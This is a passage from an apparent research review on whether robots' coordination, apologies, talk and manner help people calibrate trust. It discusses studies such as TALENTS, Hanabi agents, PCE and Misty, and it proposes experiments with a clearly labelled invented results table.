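Recent studies of robots have mostly measured how failures affect ratings. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, a robot's awareness of its own failure changed people's trust in it by an amount that depended on the kind of failure. Naderi and colleagues tested a robot that apologised after failing. Optimistic people accepted single errors and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic people wanted to see the robot correct itself. Neither result shows whether people became better at judging when to rely on the robot. If trust had been too high before the failure, a successful apology would restore the over-trust.

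Pagliarani and colleagues propose training owners through "capability onboarding", a structured first session in which they experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. Owners would see the failures for themselves, in the setting where they will later have to predict them. The survey by Wischnewski and colleagues cites one study in which a training phase improved calibration. The image training for intelligence analysts raised d' without a significant change in the criterion, but we can't assume that either result would carry over to a robot arm.

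An onboarding session could also mislead owners. If the manufacturer has the robot break 10 of 20 glasses to make an impression, owners may conclude that it normally breaks half the glasses it handles, or that it is clumsy with everything. The session should show failures at their true rate or explain how the demonstration differs from normal use, and it should include plates as well as glasses.

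To test whether onboarding reduces over-trust, researchers could randomly assign new owners to onboarding or to an equally long session on cleaning and charging the robot. Before the session, right after it and six months later, each owner would choose which items to hand to the robot from a mix of 40 plates, sturdy tumblers and thin glasses. The robot would then handle all 40, including those the owner kept back, so that researchers could see which ones it breaks. If the onboarded owners kept back more of the items that broke and still handed over as many of the others, they would have learned to judge the robot better. If they kept back more of both kinds, the session would only have made them more cautious.

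## Does good coordination go together with well-calibrated trust?

Developers of household robots work hard on quick handovers and well-timed movements. This work would also reduce over-trust if smooth coordination helped owners judge a robot accurately, but it would increase over-trust if smoothness made them trust the robot more regardless of its abilities.

### Smoothness as information and as persuasion

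Coordination might help calibrate trust because working closely with a robot gives a person constant practice in predicting it. A woman who passes plates to her robot has to anticipate when it will be ready and where its arm will go, and every handover tests her expectations. Attig and colleagues base their cooperativity scale on joint activity theory, which explains good teamwork partly by "interpredictability", meaning that the partners accurately anticipate each other's actions. A pair that coordinates well in this sense has accurate expectations, at least about movement.

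The opposing argument is that good timing and a safe grip are separate skills. A robot can reach for a wine glass at the right moment and then crush it. If the woman takes its timing as a sign of general competence, she will trust it with glasses because of an unrelated skill. Smooth work also gives her less reason to watch it.

Under both arguments, people should trust a robot more if it is both well coordinated and reliable. The predictions differ for a robot that is well coordinated but unreliable. If coordination helps people learn how reliable a robot is, those who work smoothly with this one should become better at telling when it will fail. If coordination makes people trust a robot more whether or not it is reliable, they should follow this one more often than they would an equally unreliable robot that is awkward to work with, including when it is wrong.

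### A better partner that people also trusted more

Researchers have often found that coordination and trust go together. For example, people who became less coordinated with a search rover also lost trust in it. A larger example comes from *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, which introduces TALENTS, an agent for a harder version of Overcooked in which orders expire and food can burn. TALENTS learned several typical styles of play from recorded games between other agents. During a game, it compares its partner's actions with what each type of player would have done, then adopts the strategy that suits the closest match. It keeps updating this guess in case the partner changes strategy.

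The researchers collected data from 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds: one with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with an agent trained to respond well to a varied population of simulated partners. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player, so fast reactions alone can't explain the results. After each round, people rated their workload, the team's fluency and coordination, their trust and their satisfaction.

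Teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with GAMMA or the population-trained agent. People also rated TALENTS higher on fluency and trust than the population-trained agent, but its advantage over GAMMA on these ratings was not significant. The published statistics imply that the analysis used scores from about 86 people and ratings from only about 64, so it could have missed a modest difference in trust.

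These results fit both arguments, because the agent that coordinated best also performed best. People were right to trust TALENTS more than the weaker agent, but a seven-point rating can't show whether they trusted it too much. Ratings of cooperation and trust also overlap in meaning. Attig and colleagues list reliability as one of the eight qualities of a cooperative agent, and expected ratings of cooperativity and trustworthiness to correlate substantially.

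Comparing trust between kitchens would be one way to check calibration. In games with simulated partners, TALENTS averaged 688 points in a kitchen with a hallway, while the population-trained agent averaged 232. In a kitchen that forced the players into a rigid division of labour, TALENTS averaged 28 and the population-trained agent averaged 70. Some of the human participants played in each of these kitchens. If the agents' strengths were the same with people, well-calibrated players would have trusted TALENTS more in the hallway kitchen and less in the one with forced roles. The published comparison of trust pools the kitchens, so we can't tell whether they did.

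### Equal scores, unequal trust

An older study, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), found that a team's score does not always match a person's trust in the agent. In the study, 29 people played the card game Hanabi with two agents. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play learned through reinforcement learning, using a method designed for working with unfamiliar partners. The agents have no bodies, so coordination here means understanding each other's hints and plays.

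Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly. But when people compared the agents directly, they preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and said they understood it better. The trust ratings people gave after each game did not differ significantly, so those ratings alone would not have shown that people trusted SmartBot more.

Three people scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play. Over three games, each scored 20 to 35 points more with Other-Play than with SmartBot, yet all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. If trust should depend on the points a partner helps to win, these players seem to have under-trusted Other-Play. But a team's score also depends on how well the person compensates for the agent. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Someone who has to work around a partner's odd habits can reasonably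 trust it less even when the team does well.

A follow-up suggests that people judge a partner more by its individual moves than by the final score. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Participants had a reason to care about the score, because they earned an extra dollar for each point of their average. After the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random, the correlation between the score and participants' ratings of the agent's teamwork was only 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings.

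Participants could also press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card the agent had played, 43 per cent were for cards that could have been identified as unplayable from the information the agent already had. Such blunders are evidence about an agent, which supports the idea that people learn about an agent by working closely with it. But the researchers also warn that a good move can look like a blunder to someone who can't see far enough ahead. Some agents trained by a newer learning method were among the highest rated, so people don't simply dislike learned partners.

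### How much should a robot talk?

Embodied agents can also coordinate by talking, but each message takes time. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, built a planner called PCE that treats sending a message as one possible action among others. A language model lists what the agent is assuming, such as that the cupcake is in the living room, and arranges the assumptions in a decision tree. PCE then scores each action by

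score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost.

Likelihood is the estimated chance that the assumptions behind the action are true, gain is how much the action would help if they are, and cost depends on the walking distance or the length of the message. The weight λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure that the cupcake is in the living room, and looking there has a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2. With λ = 1, looking scores 0.7 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.36. If asking its partner scores only 0.20, the agent goes to look without interrupting.

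Twelve people did household tasks in a simulated home with three versions of the agent. One used PCE to decide when to talk, one never talked, and one sent a message before every physical action. The participants rated whether the agent's actions suited their intentions, how useful and efficient it was, and whether they trusted it.

| Version | Average steps to finish | Where PCE's ratings were significantly higher |
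|---|---|---|
| PCE, talks selectively | 72.42 | – |
| Never talks | 75.67 | Appropriateness and trust |
| Always talks | 114.25 | Usefulness and efficiency |

PCE had the highest average on all four questions. Teams with the silent agent needed only about 4 per cent more steps than teams with PCE, but people trusted the silent agent significantly less. Teams with the constant talker needed 58 per cent more steps than teams with PCE, but its trust rating was not significantly lower than PCE's. In interviews, people said that constant messages interrupted their work, and that they couldn't trust a silent agent because they didn't know what it was doing. Trust therefore seems to have depended more on knowing what the agent was doing than on how quickly the work got done.

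With only 12 people, any differences may have been too small to detect. Seo and colleagues also measured trust with a single question and did not test whether that trust was warranted. They could have tested this by checking what people did when the agent gave them wrong information, such as the wrong room for the cupcake.

### An encouraging robot

Talking can also build trust without making a team measurably better at its task. In the pilot study *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, 29 people each spent about 15 minutes working with Misty, a small robot that held spoken conversations with no hidden operator, to investigate another robot's disappearance. In the first task, participants had five minutes to find the culprit among 24 suspects by asking Misty yes-or-no questions. In the second, they searched technical logs for the missing robot's location. Misty didn't have the answer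 to the second task and could only suggest ways to reason about the logs.

The neutral version of Misty answered questions and checked in briefly after long silences. The responsive version also offered help when someone seemed stuck, acknowledged frustration and encouraged people. Afterwards, people answered nine items adapted from the factory trust scale, which the researchers used to capture how it felt to work with Misty. They also rated Misty's performance on 12 items adapted from Schaefer's scale. The main analysis covered the 24 people whose conversations with Misty had worked well enough.

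| | Neutral (10 people) | Responsive (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on the factory scale, out of 100 | 39 | 67 |
| Trust on Schaefer's scale, out of 100 | 59 | 77 |
| Turns in which the robot gave helpful guidance | 68% | 84% |
| Average response time | 14.4 seconds | 17.2 seconds |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Found the culprit | 3 of 10 | 9 of 14 |

(The paper gives the response times in milliseconds, but the length of the sessions implies seconds.)

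Both differences in trust were significant, but neither difference in accuracy was. The responsive robot was also slower to reply, so it would have done worse on a measure of functional delay, and quicker turn-taking cannot explain why people trusted it more. Some of the extra trust may have been warranted, since the responsive robot gave more helpful guidance and 64 per cent of its partners found the culprit, compared with 30 per cent of the neutral robot's. That gap is large, but the study was too small to establish it reliably.

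More worryingly, the paper reports that people who did worse on the tasks tended to rate the robot as more reliable, with a correlation of about −0.4. The researchers tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so this one may be due to chance.

The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60 per cent of turns. When the researchers included them, the responsive robot's estimated advantage fell from 15 to 7 points on the factory scale and from 13 to 7 on Schaefer's, and they could no longer rule out that it was zero. People may have noticed that Misty didn't understand them and appropriately trusted it less. But the researchers suggest that a robot that can't follow a conversation also can't offer well-judged encouragement, so the persuasion may have stopped working.

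Misty's mistakes offered a chance to measure over-reliance directly. The robot sometimes misunderstood valid questions, for example by treating "orange hair" as different from the "red hair" in its records. A person who believed the resulting "no" would cross off the real culprit. Participants could grey out suspects on the screen. With a log of those clicks and the question transcripts they already had, the researchers could have counted how often people acted on wrong answers and checked whether people with the responsive robot did so more often.

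### Can good manners hide bad work?

Only an experiment that varies a robot's manner and competence separately can show whether one makes up for the other. Manor and colleagues did this with a robot dog, and people trusted an attentive dog that was bad at finding cubes about as much as one that was good at it.

The dog's manner also affected whether students felt they were working together. Among students who discussed collaboration, 75 per cent of those with the attentive but incompetent dog described a strong sense of it, compared with 50 per cent of those with the competent but distant dog. The incompetent dog had found only one useful cube, so a researcher who used this feeling to measure coordination would have ranked the less helpful partner higher.

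This is the best evidence that a robot's manner can persuade people, but it doesn't show that attentive dogs caused more over-trust than competent ones. All the dogs gave the same advice on the later puzzles, and students with competent dogs accepted the wrong answers just as often. Being good at finding cubes is little evidence of being good at puzzles, so both groups may have generalised too far. Manor and colleagues also analysed only the wrong advice. The dog's first three answers were right, but those puzzles were so easy that students who agreed with it may not have been relying on it.

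Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*. Students rated a correct but strict robot more positively than a polite but faulty one. This held for both robots tested, an arm that fetched coloured cubes (30 engineering students) and a mobile robot that visited rooms to collect letters (29 students). Each student met four versions of one robot, which was either polite or strict and either correct or faulty. The polite versions greeted people and let them choose the next cube or room.

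Differences between the two experiments could explain this. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, students met all four versions and could compare a faulty robot with a correct one, while each student in Manor and colleagues' experiment met only one dog. The polite and strict arms also had different faults. The strict arm brought cubes in an inconvenient order, but the polite arm asked which cube a student wanted and then brought another. The polite arm's error was more obvious and probably more annoying because it ignored a choice it had just offered. The students also rated trust on only two items and never had to decide whether to rely on the robot.

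### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the timing of a robot's actions independently of its reliability and then measures whether people follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. Researchers could do this with a robot arm that sorts dishes for the dishwasher or for washing by hand. A person would scrape each dish and hold it out. The arm would take it and move towards one of two racks, and the person could let it continue or press a button to send it to the other.

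Half the participants would work with a fluent arm that was ready as soon as they finished scraping. For the others, the arm would start five seconds later. In each group, the arm would choose the right rack for either 90 or 60 of 100 dishes. Its mistakes would mostly involve one kind of dish, such as painted china, so that attentive people could learn to predict them.

The table shows invented results for the arm that is right 60 times out of 100. Following the arm means letting it continue to the rack it has chosen.

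| | Follow when it is right | Follow when it is wrong | d' | c | Good decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arm | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 | 68 |
| Fluent arm, if smoothness informs people | 88% | 37% | 1.51 | −0.42 | 78 |
| Fluent arm, if smoothness persuades people | 92% | 71% | 0.85 | −0.98 | 67 |

If smoothness helps people tell when the arm is right, d' rises. If it only makes them more willing to follow the arm, d' hardly changes, but the criterion falls and over-reliance rises from 50 to 71 per cent. An experiment with only the 90 per cent arm could easily miss this harm, because following that arm more often usually leads people to the right rack.

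The experimenters would have to keep timing and reliability separate. Everyone should sort the same number of dishes, since people with the slow arm would otherwise see fewer successes and failures in the same time. The delay must not depend on whether the arm is about to be right or wrong, or people could use it to predict errors. Everyone should learn the correct rack after each dish, at the same pace, so that corrections don't make the unreliable arm less fluent. The experimenters should then confirm the difference in fluency with measured delays and with ratings that leave out the fluency scale's statement about trust.

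Smooth coordination could also make people trust the arm more at first, then later help them judge when to trust it. During the first ten dishes, people have seen few mistakes and may judge the arm largely by its timing. By the last ten, they may have learned to stop it when it picks up painted china. The researchers should therefore compare early and late trials, pooling choices across people.
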